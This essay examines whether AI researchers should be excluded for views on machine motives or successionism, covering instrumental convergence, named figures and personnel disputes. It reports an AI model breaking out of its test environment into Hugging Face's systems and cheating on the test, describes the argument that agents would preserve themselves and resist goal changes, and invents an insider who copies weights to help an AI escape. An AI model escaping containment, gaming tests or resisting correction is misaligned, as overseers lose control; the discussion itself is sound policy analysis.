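# Should AI researchers be screened or restricted for their views on machine motives?

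## The question and the terms it needs

The people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what their systems want, whether those systems want anything, and what should become of humanity if machines surpass it. One dispute in AI governance is whether such opinions should ever count against someone who does this work or applies to do it. Part of the worry is about who will control the systems. Bengio wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that the first people to handle a far superior system will have "something like dynamite in their hands", and that they should have high ethical standards and training in rigorous procedures. A more pointed worry is about particular beliefs. Hendrycks (2026) charged in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies (people who judge acts by the total welfare they produce) imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might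 risk human extinction to get it. Someone who accepts that charge could conclude that such people should not build AI. Some would also exclude anyone who expects AI to be harmless, because they think such a person will be careless, or anyone who thinks machines have desires of their own.

### What a machine's motives are

"Machine motives" are the goals, drives or preferences that an AI system has or behaves as if it has. The term does not imply that the system feels anything.

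Ordinary training can produce motives in this thin sense. In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, a rule for scoring what the system does, and training adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores higher. Bengio counts the result as a system with goals. Those goals may differ from the ones the engineers had in mind. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in surroundings with plenty of keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests.

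A machine can have goals without having an inner life. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drive" for goals that a machine adopts as means to something else, because it suggests a felt urge. He observed that people do not normally have a drive to file their tax returns, yet they file them. A machine can also have a goal without pursuing it single-mindedly. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* calls machines "pseudo-agents" if they push towards an outcome in many circumstances but don't take every chance to bring it about. So someone who agrees that AI systems have goals may not believe that those systems have feelings or pursue their goals at every opportunity.

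### The main views

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, denies that machines have motives. He wrote in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that computers have no intentions apart from their instructions, and that even a superintelligent one (a system far beyond human ability) would sit and wait for input. His example was the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the model to pursue advanced exploitation; on Kaplan's account it cheated on the test, finished the task and reported its results. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, described the same summer's events as a swarm of rogue agents hacking its way out of containment. Kaplan was writing the day after the story broke, with little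 to go on, but better facts would not have settled the whole disagreement, because some of it is about words. Kaplan calls it a bug when a system departs from what its makers meant, while Bengio describes much the same thing as a system competently pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend.

Other people accept that AI will have motives but expect them to be benign by default. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) lends this view some support. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values, and a brilliant machine with an absurd goal is highly unrealistic. But values that grew out of survival need not be kind. Thorstad also offers a simple example. He gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed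 up the research. It refused, with sensible moral reasons. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence about what the same model would do with tools and a long task, and Thorstad himself claims only that the leading arguments for danger fall short.

Bengio holds nearly the opposite view. He argues that a system could come to seek survival, power and knowledge even if nobody asked it to, because they are useful for almost any goal, and that somebody might also program a survival goal. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued in Persuasion that such systems would be agents rather than tools and would pursue their own objectives.

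The view that AI systems have desires that matter morally combines a factual claim, that a system has desires in some richer sense than the chest-opening agent does, with a moral claim, that it would be wrong to ignore them. Hendrycks criticizes a related but more extreme view, on which the welfare of future AIs could outweigh the survival of humans. People can worry about how companies treat their models without wanting humanity to disappear, just as many people do who think the desires of animals matter.

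Successionism is the view that AI may rightly succeed humanity, even if humans die out. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox journalist Sigal Samuel's definition, in which successionists regard AI as "our rightful heir" and think it wrong to hold the machines down. Torres objects that the label lets too many people escape criticism. Many in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want "posthumans", transformed versions of themselves, to replace the biological species. Anyone drafting a rule against successionists would have to decide whether it covered these people.

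### Two theses behind the predictions

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. Bostrom argues, for example, that an agent with a goal that extends into the future can probably make success more likely by still existing then, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on existing. The same reasoning gives it a reason to stop anyone from altering its final goals, and to acquire resources. Thorstad objects that this shows only that power would help an agent, not that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue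 power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, analyzed instrumental convergence formally and found some truth in it. But he also found that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, which limits how much the thesis can predict. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the agents that worry people.

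The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples include a machine whose only fundamental aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the foolishness of a life of sand-counting does not refute the thesis. The thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open how likely any pairing is. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to its use in the standard argument for extinction risk, which adds a second premise that AI may reach superintelligent levels at which humans lose control. They find that this premise needs a notion of general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, so the argument uses "intelligence" in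 two different senses. They still accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage. Häggström (2021) granted that they had captured an important part of how many researchers think, but defended the argument. Bengio replies to people who deny that goals and intelligence are separable at all that AI researchers routinely change the goals of learning machines, and can give one the sole goal of winning at Go.

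Competent people are still arguing about both theses. A researcher who accepts or rejects either one has not thereby shown ignorance or bad faith.

### From prediction to action

A prediction is a belief about how AI systems do or will behave, and evidence can show it to be true or false. A value judgement is a belief about which outcomes would be good. An intention is a person's plan to act, and an action is what the person then does.

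Even the best-known argument about power-seeking mixes the first two. In Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out, it has six steps:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, whose goals suit human purposes, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
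4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The first five are predictions, but the sixth is largely a value judgement. Thorstad mentions that someone might reject it on the grounds that our posthuman replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Two researchers could therefore agree on every forecast about machine behaviour and still disagree about whether the outcome would be bad.

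People can predict an outcome without approving of it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI developer who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other way for things to go once superintelligence arrived, and he feared extinction more. A rule against people who expect humans to lose control would apply to him, as would a carelessly worded rule against successionists, although he does not want that outcome.

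A value judgement is also different from a plan. Thorstad's remark about the bank uses a human example to make a point about machines. He thinks it would be good to have more money, but he has no intention of robbing anyone. People often think something would be good without planning to bring it about, because the means would be wrong, illegal or too much trouble.

An intention, in turn, may not lead to action. An employee who plans to steal a secret model, for example, may find that copying it requires a colleague's approval, and so never steal it. Bengio had a similar safeguard in mind when he suggested that committees, rather than individuals, should make the important decisions in the first tests of a very powerful system.

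People who share a prediction also act on it in different ways. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* covers Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of AI. The headline quotes Evan Hubinger, who fears the same outcome and still works there. Some people who share the fear stay because they think dangerous systems will be built anyway and would rather careful people built them first.

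Even if a belief does not imply a harmful act, it might make one somewhat more likely, as debt does with theft. Only evidence about people could show whether a belief has this effect, and how large it is.

### Five researchers

Five invented people will serve as test cases. They do the same job at the same imaginary AI developer, equally well, and all of them can reach the weights of an unreleased model. (Weights are the numbers that training produces; anyone who copies the file has, in effect, copied the model.)

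- Abbott expects AI to be harmless. She runs the safety tests that her job requires and thinks most of them a waste of time. She would regard human extinction as a disaster and does not believe it will happen.
- Brandt expects advanced AI to seek power. He spends his days on methods for detecting and stopping it, and would like the company to slow down.
- Coyle thinks that current systems have morally important desires. She has asked her managers to keep old models in storage instead of deleting them, and she accepts it when they refuse.
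- Dunne would welcome AI successors, even if no humans remained. He says so at dinner. He also obeys every rule, reports his own mistakes and has no plan to hurry the succession along.
- Eriksen plans to help an AI escape human control by copying its weights to a server outside the company. He has told nobody and has not yet done anything.

Abbott and Brandt disagree about a prediction. Coyle holds a belief about present systems and a value judgement, while Dunne's distinctive opinion is only a value judgement. Only Eriksen intends harm, and his beliefs are deliberately left unspecified. He might pity the model, as Coyle does, share Dunne's hopes for the future, or want money from a buyer.

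### Ways of keeping someone out

"Screening" and "restriction" cover measures that differ greatly in severity. The table lists them from mildest to harshest, but the order is rough because losing a grant may hurt a scientist who depends on grants more than being dismissed hurts an engineer.

| Means of exclusion | Who wields it | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|
| Social stigma | Colleagues, conference organisers, journalists | Reputation, invitations, collaborators |
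| Refusal to hire | Companies, universities, public laboratories | A post he or she does not yet have |
| Dismissal | The present employer | A post, and the access that goes with it |
| Loss of funding | Grantmakers, government research agencies, investors | The means to run a project |
| Denial of access | Employers' security staff; governments, through clearances and export controls | Use of particular models, data or computers |
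| Refusal of a licence | A licensing body with powers from the state | The whole occupation, at every employer |
| Criminal penalty | Legislatures, prosecutors and courts | Money or liberty |

In 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, as Miotti recounts in Persuasion. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue for sorting staff by risk instead, so that American developers can keep recruiting abroad. Both approaches are based on security and foreign ties, not on anyone's views about machine motives.

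No known law, bill or licence rule makes a belief about machine motives a condition of AI work. The US Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and at the start of December Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still found it unclear what the next Congress would attempt. The AI safety proposals in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, concern systems and conduct. One would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and another would bar the release of superintelligence. The harshest towards individuals, a bill that Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans, would set criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorised systems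 or disable technical safeguards. Eriksen might well break such a law once he acted, but Dunne would not. In Britain, Miotti reports, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit building superintelligence.

S. 5601, a Senate bill of September 2026, is the American proposal closest to screening people. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would require the Defense Department's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet personnel and guard against insider threats, meaning theft, leaks or sabotage by people with authorised access. The reported terms don't include any question about belief, so a company that asked applicants about machine motives would be doing so by its own choice. Stigma, refusal to hire, dismissal and the withdrawal of private money also require no new law, so a researcher could lose a career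 over such a belief even if the country's legislature had never discussed it.

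## Excluding people who would accept AI replacing humanity

In July 2025 Michael Druggan left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after arguing on X that it could be selfish to stop a superior machine from existing. TechIssuesToday, a small technology news site, reproduced one exchange from a screenshot because Druggan had deleted his post. Another user had written "I would prefer my child to live", and Druggan replied, "Selfish tbh." In a longer post he imagined a future AI with 10¹⁰⁰ times the moral significance of a human. He wrote that doing anything to prevent such an AI "would be extremely selfish of me", even if it threatened him and the people he cared about most.

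He later said that he was not "anti-human" and did not want extinction. He explained his "worthy successor" philosophy as the view that intelligence and emotion give a being its moral significance, whatever its DNA, and that superintelligence is "worth the risk". That is milder than the posts sounded. Many people build AI despite thinking it might kill everyone, so Druggan stands out for the number he used rather than for accepting some risk of extinction. A being worth 10¹⁰⁰ humans would outweigh all of the roughly 8 billion people alive even if the chance of creating it were one in 10⁹⁰, because 10¹⁰⁰ × 10⁻⁹⁰ is 10¹⁰, or 10 billion human lives. Druggan may never have done this sum, and he might reject it. But someone who reasons with such numbers can justify almost any risk to humanity, and it is fair to worry about that in a person who builds AI.

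Druggan attributed his departure to "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy." TechIssuesToday says that xAI dismissed him, whereas Hendrycks, who quotes the same announcement, says only that Druggan no longer worked there. In 2023, Musk had promised to pay the legal bills of people whose employers treated them unfairly over posts on X. According to PUPUWEB, another minor site, Musk responded to the news about Druggan with "Philosophical disagreements."

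Taken at face value, Musk's reply means that Druggan lost his job for the opinion itself. Hendrycks suspects the reason was public relations, since AI companies know how such views look when employees voice them openly. In February 2025, xAI had also told an engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, to delete a post ranking its unreleased model Grok 3 or lose his job. He resigned over the post, which had nothing to do with succession. TechIssuesToday doesn't mention Druggan breaking a safety rule or misusing his access, and xAI may never have considered whether he was dangerous. Dunne, the invented researcher who says much the same things at dinner, would probably have kept his job.

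### What successionists say

Richard Sutton, who is far better known, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, pioneered reinforcement learning and used to work at Google DeepMind. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that in 2023 he said AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession." Garrison Lovely, who wrote the article, describes an earlier talk in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*. In that 2015 talk, Sutton asked his audience whether, if everything failed and AI killed everyone, it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life."

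Sutton has more than one reason for thinking that it would not. He told Lovely that biological extinction was beside the point because human understanding and intelligence could continue without flesh-and-blood people, according to a Swedish translation of the article on Marxistarkiv. On this view, the successor inherits something from humanity. Hendrycks quotes him saying on another occasion that extinction would be OK if humans were really "holding the universe back" from being as good as it could be. This second reason doesn't require the successor to inherit anything, and Sutton did not say that its condition was met. He also calls succession inevitable and wants people to prepare for it without fear. But that prediction is a poor reason to approve of succession, just as knowing that we will die is a poor reason to stop going to the doctor.

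Larry Page's view is known only through other people's accounts. The MIT professor Max Tegmark recalled in a book that Page, a Google co-founder, argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites the book by way of the Wall Street Journal. Page reportedly accused Musk of "speciesism", meaning that Musk favoured his own species without good reason. Jacobin reports that Page has also dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". If Tegmark remembered correctly, the word "desirable" makes Page's claim a value judgement as well as a forecast. Still, an argument at a party is weak evidence of what Page believes a decade later, and even weaker evidence of what he would do.

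Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has openly made the case for letting AI replace humanity. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Sigal Samuel attended for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He reasons that consciousness, which he defines as the capacity for experience and moral value, may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that currently carries its flame. If AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of bliss that humans can't imagine, he suggests that people should let it.

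That question alone doesn't justify ending humanity, because humans could create successors and survive alongside them, just as one torch can light another and go on burning. To justify replacement, Faggella would also have to show that humans and their successors could not both survive, or that the successors could use resources so much better that humans ought to give way. Futurism also identifies a tension in how successionists treat humans as an expendable stepping stone while presupposing that conscious beings, including humans, have an important role in the cosmos.

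Over drinks after the symposium, the guests disagreed with each other. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, though he expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company, whom Samuel does not name, thought nobody needed to survive. He reasoned that AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them, and "on the cosmic level" he was okay with that. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but attending doesn't show that someone holds these views. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went there to argue that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed. An employer who used the guest list as a blacklist would therefore exclude Carson too.

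Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, argues from physics and evolution more than from happiness. Vox describes his movement as faith in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence, which people should help along by developing AI as fast as possible. Verdon writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate." This reasoning matters for predicting how successionists would behave at work. Someone who hopes for a universe of happy minds has to care a great deal about which AI gets built, and has more reason to be selective than someone who trusts the universe's drive towards intelligence.

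### What Bengio wanted to outlaw

In autumn 2023, Lovely asked Yoshua Bengio about Page's reported view in an interview transcribed in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Bengio said the view gave him the creeps. He feared that somebody would build machines superior to people and attached to their own wants instead of people's. He added, "I personally think this should be criminalized", as with human cloning.

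"This" could refer to the view or to the act of building such AI. When Lovely asked Bengio what exactly the crime would be, he said it would be "to bring about, or to work towards bringing about," AI systems that could overpower humans and "have their own self interest by design." He described only actions, although the episode's topic list says he wants to criminalize Page's "AI aspirations", which makes it sound as if hoping for such AI would be a crime. The comparison with cloning fits, because a ban on cloning people forbids the procedure but leaves anyone free to say that cloning would be wonderful.

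Bengio's proposed offence would be quite broad, since "work towards" would cover failed attempts and perhaps some early research. But it would not cover a developer whose system picked up a survival goal by accident in training, an outcome Bengio also fears, because the developer would not have given it that goal "by design". Sutton and Page could keep expressing their views, and Dunne could welcome successors without committing a crime. Abbott, who expects AI to be harmless, could still commit one by building a self-interested system because a customer wanted it.

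Later in the interview Bengio suggests that society might let only "trustworthy people" build such systems. He compares them with the designers of drugs and aircraft, who have to show that they can work safely, so he seems to be thinking more about competence and care than opinions. But he also thinks motives matter. Even if somebody found a method for making safe AI, he says, the small minority of people who want machines to be independent of humanity, with their own interests and self-preservation, could use the same method to build them.

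### The 10% figure

Reports of Druggan's departure included the claim that about 10% of AI researchers would accept human extinction if a superior AI took over. PUPUWEB gives no source for the figure, and TechIssuesToday found it in Reddit comments. It seems to come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he wrote that he had met a surprising number of people who seemed "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals." Judging from talks with hundreds of colleagues, he thought the share of AI developers who felt this way was more than 1% and "maybe as high as 10%."

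So the 10% began as the top of a range that Critch guessed from conversations with colleagues, who were not a random sample. People may be more willing to bring up the end of humanity with someone known for worrying about it, and some may say outrageous things to see how he reacts. He also defines successionism broadly, as foreseeing and accepting that machines will drive humans extinct within our lifetimes. The causes he lists include hatred of humanity, romantic love for an AI, the feeling that AIs are humanity's children, and short-sightedness, which he compares to an oil executive's neglect of global warming. Under this definition, an engineer who cares only about next year's bonus could fall into the same category as Faggella, who has thought about the matter for years.

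Hendrycks attributes two more exact estimates to Critch. According to these, about 5% of AI professionals think that AI will be fitter for survival and that humans should go extinct, as most species do, while about 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. If the two groups don't overlap, they total 15%, which is above the range Critch himself gave in 2024. Hendrycks takes the figures to suggest that utilitarian reasons for accepting extinction are twice as common in the industry as evolutionary ones. Impressions are weak evidence for that comparison, and a person can think AI morally superior without being a utilitarian.

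None of these writers cites a survey for the figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes an AI Impacts survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, not whether they would accept it. Half of the respondents said 5% or more. Obsolete notes that in a 2022 survey, nearly half gave at least 10%. Unlike Critch's 10%, that figure is a probability of disaster, and the researchers who gave it may dread the disaster. Samuel's conversation on the hotel balcony shows that at least one researcher at a major AI company accepts extinction. Vox also says that successionism is no longer a fringe view, but a gathering of invited enthusiasts is poor evidence for that.

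### What the critics recommend

Of the people who have raised the alarm, Hendrycks comes closest to asking for exclusion. He calls the influence of utilitarianism on AI development a severe insider threat, and he says the government should not allow extreme beliefs, especially those that recommend human extinction, to guide that development. He argues that once AI can do most AI research, companies will depend less on talented individuals, some of whom are utilitarians, and that it "may make good sense" at that point for the US government to block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats". He doesn't specify how. The government might order dismissals, or it might leave the staff alone and inspect the values they train into the models.

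For now, he recommends that AIs follow commonsense morality. He also offers a theory called Eigenism, in which how much each individual cares about others depends on how closely connected they are. A model trained on that theory would have no reason to replace its users' grandchildren with a larger number of happy strangers.

Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the industry figures he names would endorse human extinction, but he worries about what they would do in a dilemma. If voters decided to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge, a utilitarian at a company who thought the AIs would govern better might be tempted to release them anyway. Someone might do that, but his evidence about particular leaders is mostly biographical: a house that two of them shared in 2016, and a couple of marriages. The statements he cites in favour of handing over control come from two people associated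 with Forethought, a think tank. Hendrycks acknowledges that one of them was comparing rule by AI with rule by a single human dictator. Plenty of people with no interest in utilitarianism might hesitate over that choice.

Utilitarians could also oppose replacing humanity, either because they doubt that machines can be happy or because they fear that enormous numbers of machines would be miserable. Effective altruism, the movement from which Hendrycks says many of these employees come, has for years treated AI as a threat to human existence. According to Scientific American, critics complain that this worry distracts from the harm AI already does. Although the philosophy might make some people reckless, it has led others to spend their careers trying to prevent extinction.

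In *With great power comes great responsibility* (2025), Häggström charges that the leading AI developers "have not asked us for permission to risk our lives" and calls their behaviour a "unilateral moral trespass against humanity." He objects there to the reckless speed at which they are transforming society. That objection would apply even if all their employees cared about humanity, so it doesn't imply anything about whom they should hire.

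David Krueger, a former student of Bengio's, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry "want to see humanity replaced by AI", which they regard as the next step in evolution. In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he named computer chips as a key point for intervention, because developers can't keep racing without huge numbers of chips and the energy for data centres. Critch, who puts humanity's chance of surviving AI at about 15%, recommends social movements that celebrate humanity, laws that require human involvement in industry, and businesses such as healthcare that serve people rather than machines. Both men fear successionists, but the measures they propose would work the same way whatever people at AI companies believed.

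### The argument for exclusion

The worries above add up to an argument that is stronger than any of these writers makes it alone. It has four premises:

1. Someone who would accept the replacement of humanity has less reason than other people to prevent a catastrophe.
2. Work on advanced AI gives a person power over everyone.
3. The public has not consented to replacement by machines.
4. Other positions of trust exclude people who are hostile to the purpose of the position.

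Therefore, the argument concludes, AI developers should keep such people out.

**Successionists may have less reason to prevent a catastrophe.** If a model started copying itself to outside servers, Brandt would raise the alarm because it is his job and because he wants his family and everyone else to live. Dunne has the same job, and perhaps a family, but he could regard the loss of humanity as an acceptable sacrifice. Critch adds that technical safety work does not remove the problem, because if researchers learn to make AI perfectly obedient, it will obey successionists too.

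The obvious objection is that a person may welcome some successors and dread others. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the companion website to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who want a future full of strange and varied minds should fear building the wrong one. Most possible minds would not value variety, and a resource-hungry one could leave no room for any other civilization. Druggan's number also implies that successionists should be extremely cautious. If a worthy successor is worth 10¹⁰⁰ humans, even a tiny improvement in the odds of getting one justifies a long delay. Most successionists presumably also care about the people alive today, for whom extinction would be a disaster whatever came afterwards.

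This is a good objection to treating all successionists as saboteurs, but it doesn't fully refute the premise. It hardly applies to people who want maximum speed and trust evolution to choose the winner. Even careful successionists may disagree with their colleagues at a critical moment, when they become convinced that the system in front of them is the worthy successor. They might be mistaken, and they would have less reason than Brandt to insist that humans keep the power to correct the mistake. So the premise holds in some situations, though this may make very little difference to what someone like Dunne does.

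Most employees of an AI developer don't have the power over everyone that the argument for exclusion assumes. A person who writes billing software can't disempower humanity, and even researchers close to the models usually need colleagues to approve and carry out their plans. The premise fits two kinds of job better. Anyone who can copy the weights could release a dangerous model, and the small teams that shape a model's values influence every copy the company runs. Limiting the premise to these jobs answers the objection, but an argument about access to weights gives no grounds for keeping Dunne out of the industry, or even out of the rest of the company.

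A hiring rule would also affect junior staff most and miss any founder or controlling shareholder who shared their opinions. Page was never an applicant at Google, and an xAI engineer who had a philosophical disagreement with Musk could lose their job but could not remove him. A defender of exclusion can correctly answer that a rule which stops some dangerous people is better than no rule, but it would be odd to describe it as protection against the people who decide what the company builds.

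Hardly anybody has consented to AI replacing humanity. Hendrycks thinks it would be "profoundly undemocratic" to let a worldview that most of the public rejects guide a transformative technology, and Häggström makes a related complaint about permission. But the public hasn't consented to the risks of Brandt's work either. In his conversation with Bengio, Lovely cited polling in which large majorities of Americans opposed the creation of superintelligence. If the lack of consent is a reason to exclude Dunne, it is also a reason to exclude everyone else who works on such a system.

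One can reply that it matters who takes risks on other people's behalf. Passengers who had no say in choosing the driver would still prefer one who minds crashing. But that preference depends on the driver's reasons for avoiding a crash, so the reply relies on the argument's first premise again. Concern about consent alone would instead support giving the public a say in whether companies build these systems at all.

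**Positions of trust.** A church does not ordain atheists, and a charity that campaigns against gambling would not appoint a casino owner to run it, because people who reject an organisation's settled purpose can't serve it well. AI developers have no such agreed purpose. In the same interview, Lovely said that DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to create artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas), and a successionist can share that aim wholeheartedly. People also often do a job well while disliking the business it serves, as a vegetarian can when inspecting slaughterhouses.

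Some jobs at an AI developer do have a settled purpose, though. The person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release is there to protect human beings, so someone content to see them replaced is a strange choice. This seems to be the best case for taking successionism into account, but it applies to only a handful of jobs. Even there, a manager who knows Dunne has other evidence, for example his record of obeying rules he didn't write and reporting his own mistakes. A frank successionist with that record may be safer than a stranger who gives all the right answers. The case for keeping successionists out of all AI research is much weaker, because it needs every premise to hold even for jobs where most of them don't.

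### Whom the rule would cover

The argument leaves out the people Torres worries about, who want transformed humans rather than AIs to take over. Some hope these posthumans would live alongside biological humans, and others hope they would replace them. Torres thinks the first outcome would lead to the second anyway, because posthumans who ran everything would see ordinary humans as useless and as using up resources they wanted. If Torres is right, a rule against successionists would still let in people whose preferred future is just as deadly.

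A wider rule would exclude leading figures in both AI development and AI safety. Torres's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, for saying that humans will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for writing that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Another is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Obsolete calls a cofounder of the AI safety field. He is also one of the people who have done most to warn the world about extinction by AI.

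Torres's list rests partly on prediction. Torres acknowledges that Amodei has not publicly said the biological species should die out, and probably never would, but infers that it would die out if Amodei's hopes came true. Amodei could hold those hopes and reject the inference. It also matters how the change happens. If people altered themselves by choice over many generations, the old species might disappear without anyone being killed, and Vox points out that humans have been altering themselves at least since farming changed the shape of their jaws. The people who declined would be the hard case, because they would have to live among much more powerful beings and would have no more control over the outcome than under AI successors.

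An employer would have trouble wording a question about this. Dunne would say yes to "Would you accept a future with no biological humans in it?", but so might a candidate who merely expects our descendants in a million years to be a different species. If the employer asked only about AI successors that replace humans outright, the biologist on the hotel balcony could truthfully say no, because he wants a merger, even though he expects most people to be left out of it.

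## Excluding people for what they predict or believe about AI behaviour

Few researchers share Dunne's hopes for the future, but many disagree with each other about what AI systems will do. Employers, colleagues and campaigners have put pressure on people at both ends of that disagreement, and on people who think machines may feel something.

### People who expect danger

In March 2024 the US government was about to give Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, a senior post at its new AI Safety Institute. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that some staff members and scientists had threatened to resign because they feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism,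 which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also complained that the agency had rushed his hiring.

The evidence for a revolt is weak, since VentureBeat relied on anonymous sources and did not say whether they worked at NIST. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway. Her department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, named him Head of AI Safety, and Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes her calling the new leaders "the best in their fields".

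The main objection concerned Christiano's beliefs and associates. VentureBeat's sources did not accuse him of misconduct or ignorance, and Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who understood the staff's apprehension, thought him "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's main tasks. The worry about objectivity has some basis, because an evaluator who expects catastrophe may read an ambiguous test result as alarming. But Abbott, who expects AI to be harmless, may read it as reassuring, and anyone who has thought about the subject will probably have some expectation. An institute would do better to fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results and have people with different expectations score them.

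OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is harder to interpret. The company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had been outspoken. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans above 10%. Wang had written that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

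On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that OpenAI's security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, whom they suspected of the leak. A week later OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies that he leaked anything to The Information.

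OpenAI said it fired the three researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision was not about raising safety concerns, according to a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken the rules more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI's public statements did not identify the information.

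The researchers deny sharing anything confidential outside the company and say nobody explained in writing what they had mishandled. They describe different reasons for their firings. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it cited her access to an executive's email, although she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

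Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI had real secrets to protect. Even Anthropic told its employees not to share model architectures with METR's staff, to whom it was giving "employee-like access" at about the same time. OpenAI had also let the three publish their pessimistic opinions, which a company that wanted to get rid of people with those opinions would be unlikely to do. But it dismissed three prominent safety campaigners on the same day and told the public very little. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If so, many of their colleagues might have failed the same inspection. It would help to know how OpenAI treats an employee who uses Signal to talk to outsiders about something other than safety.

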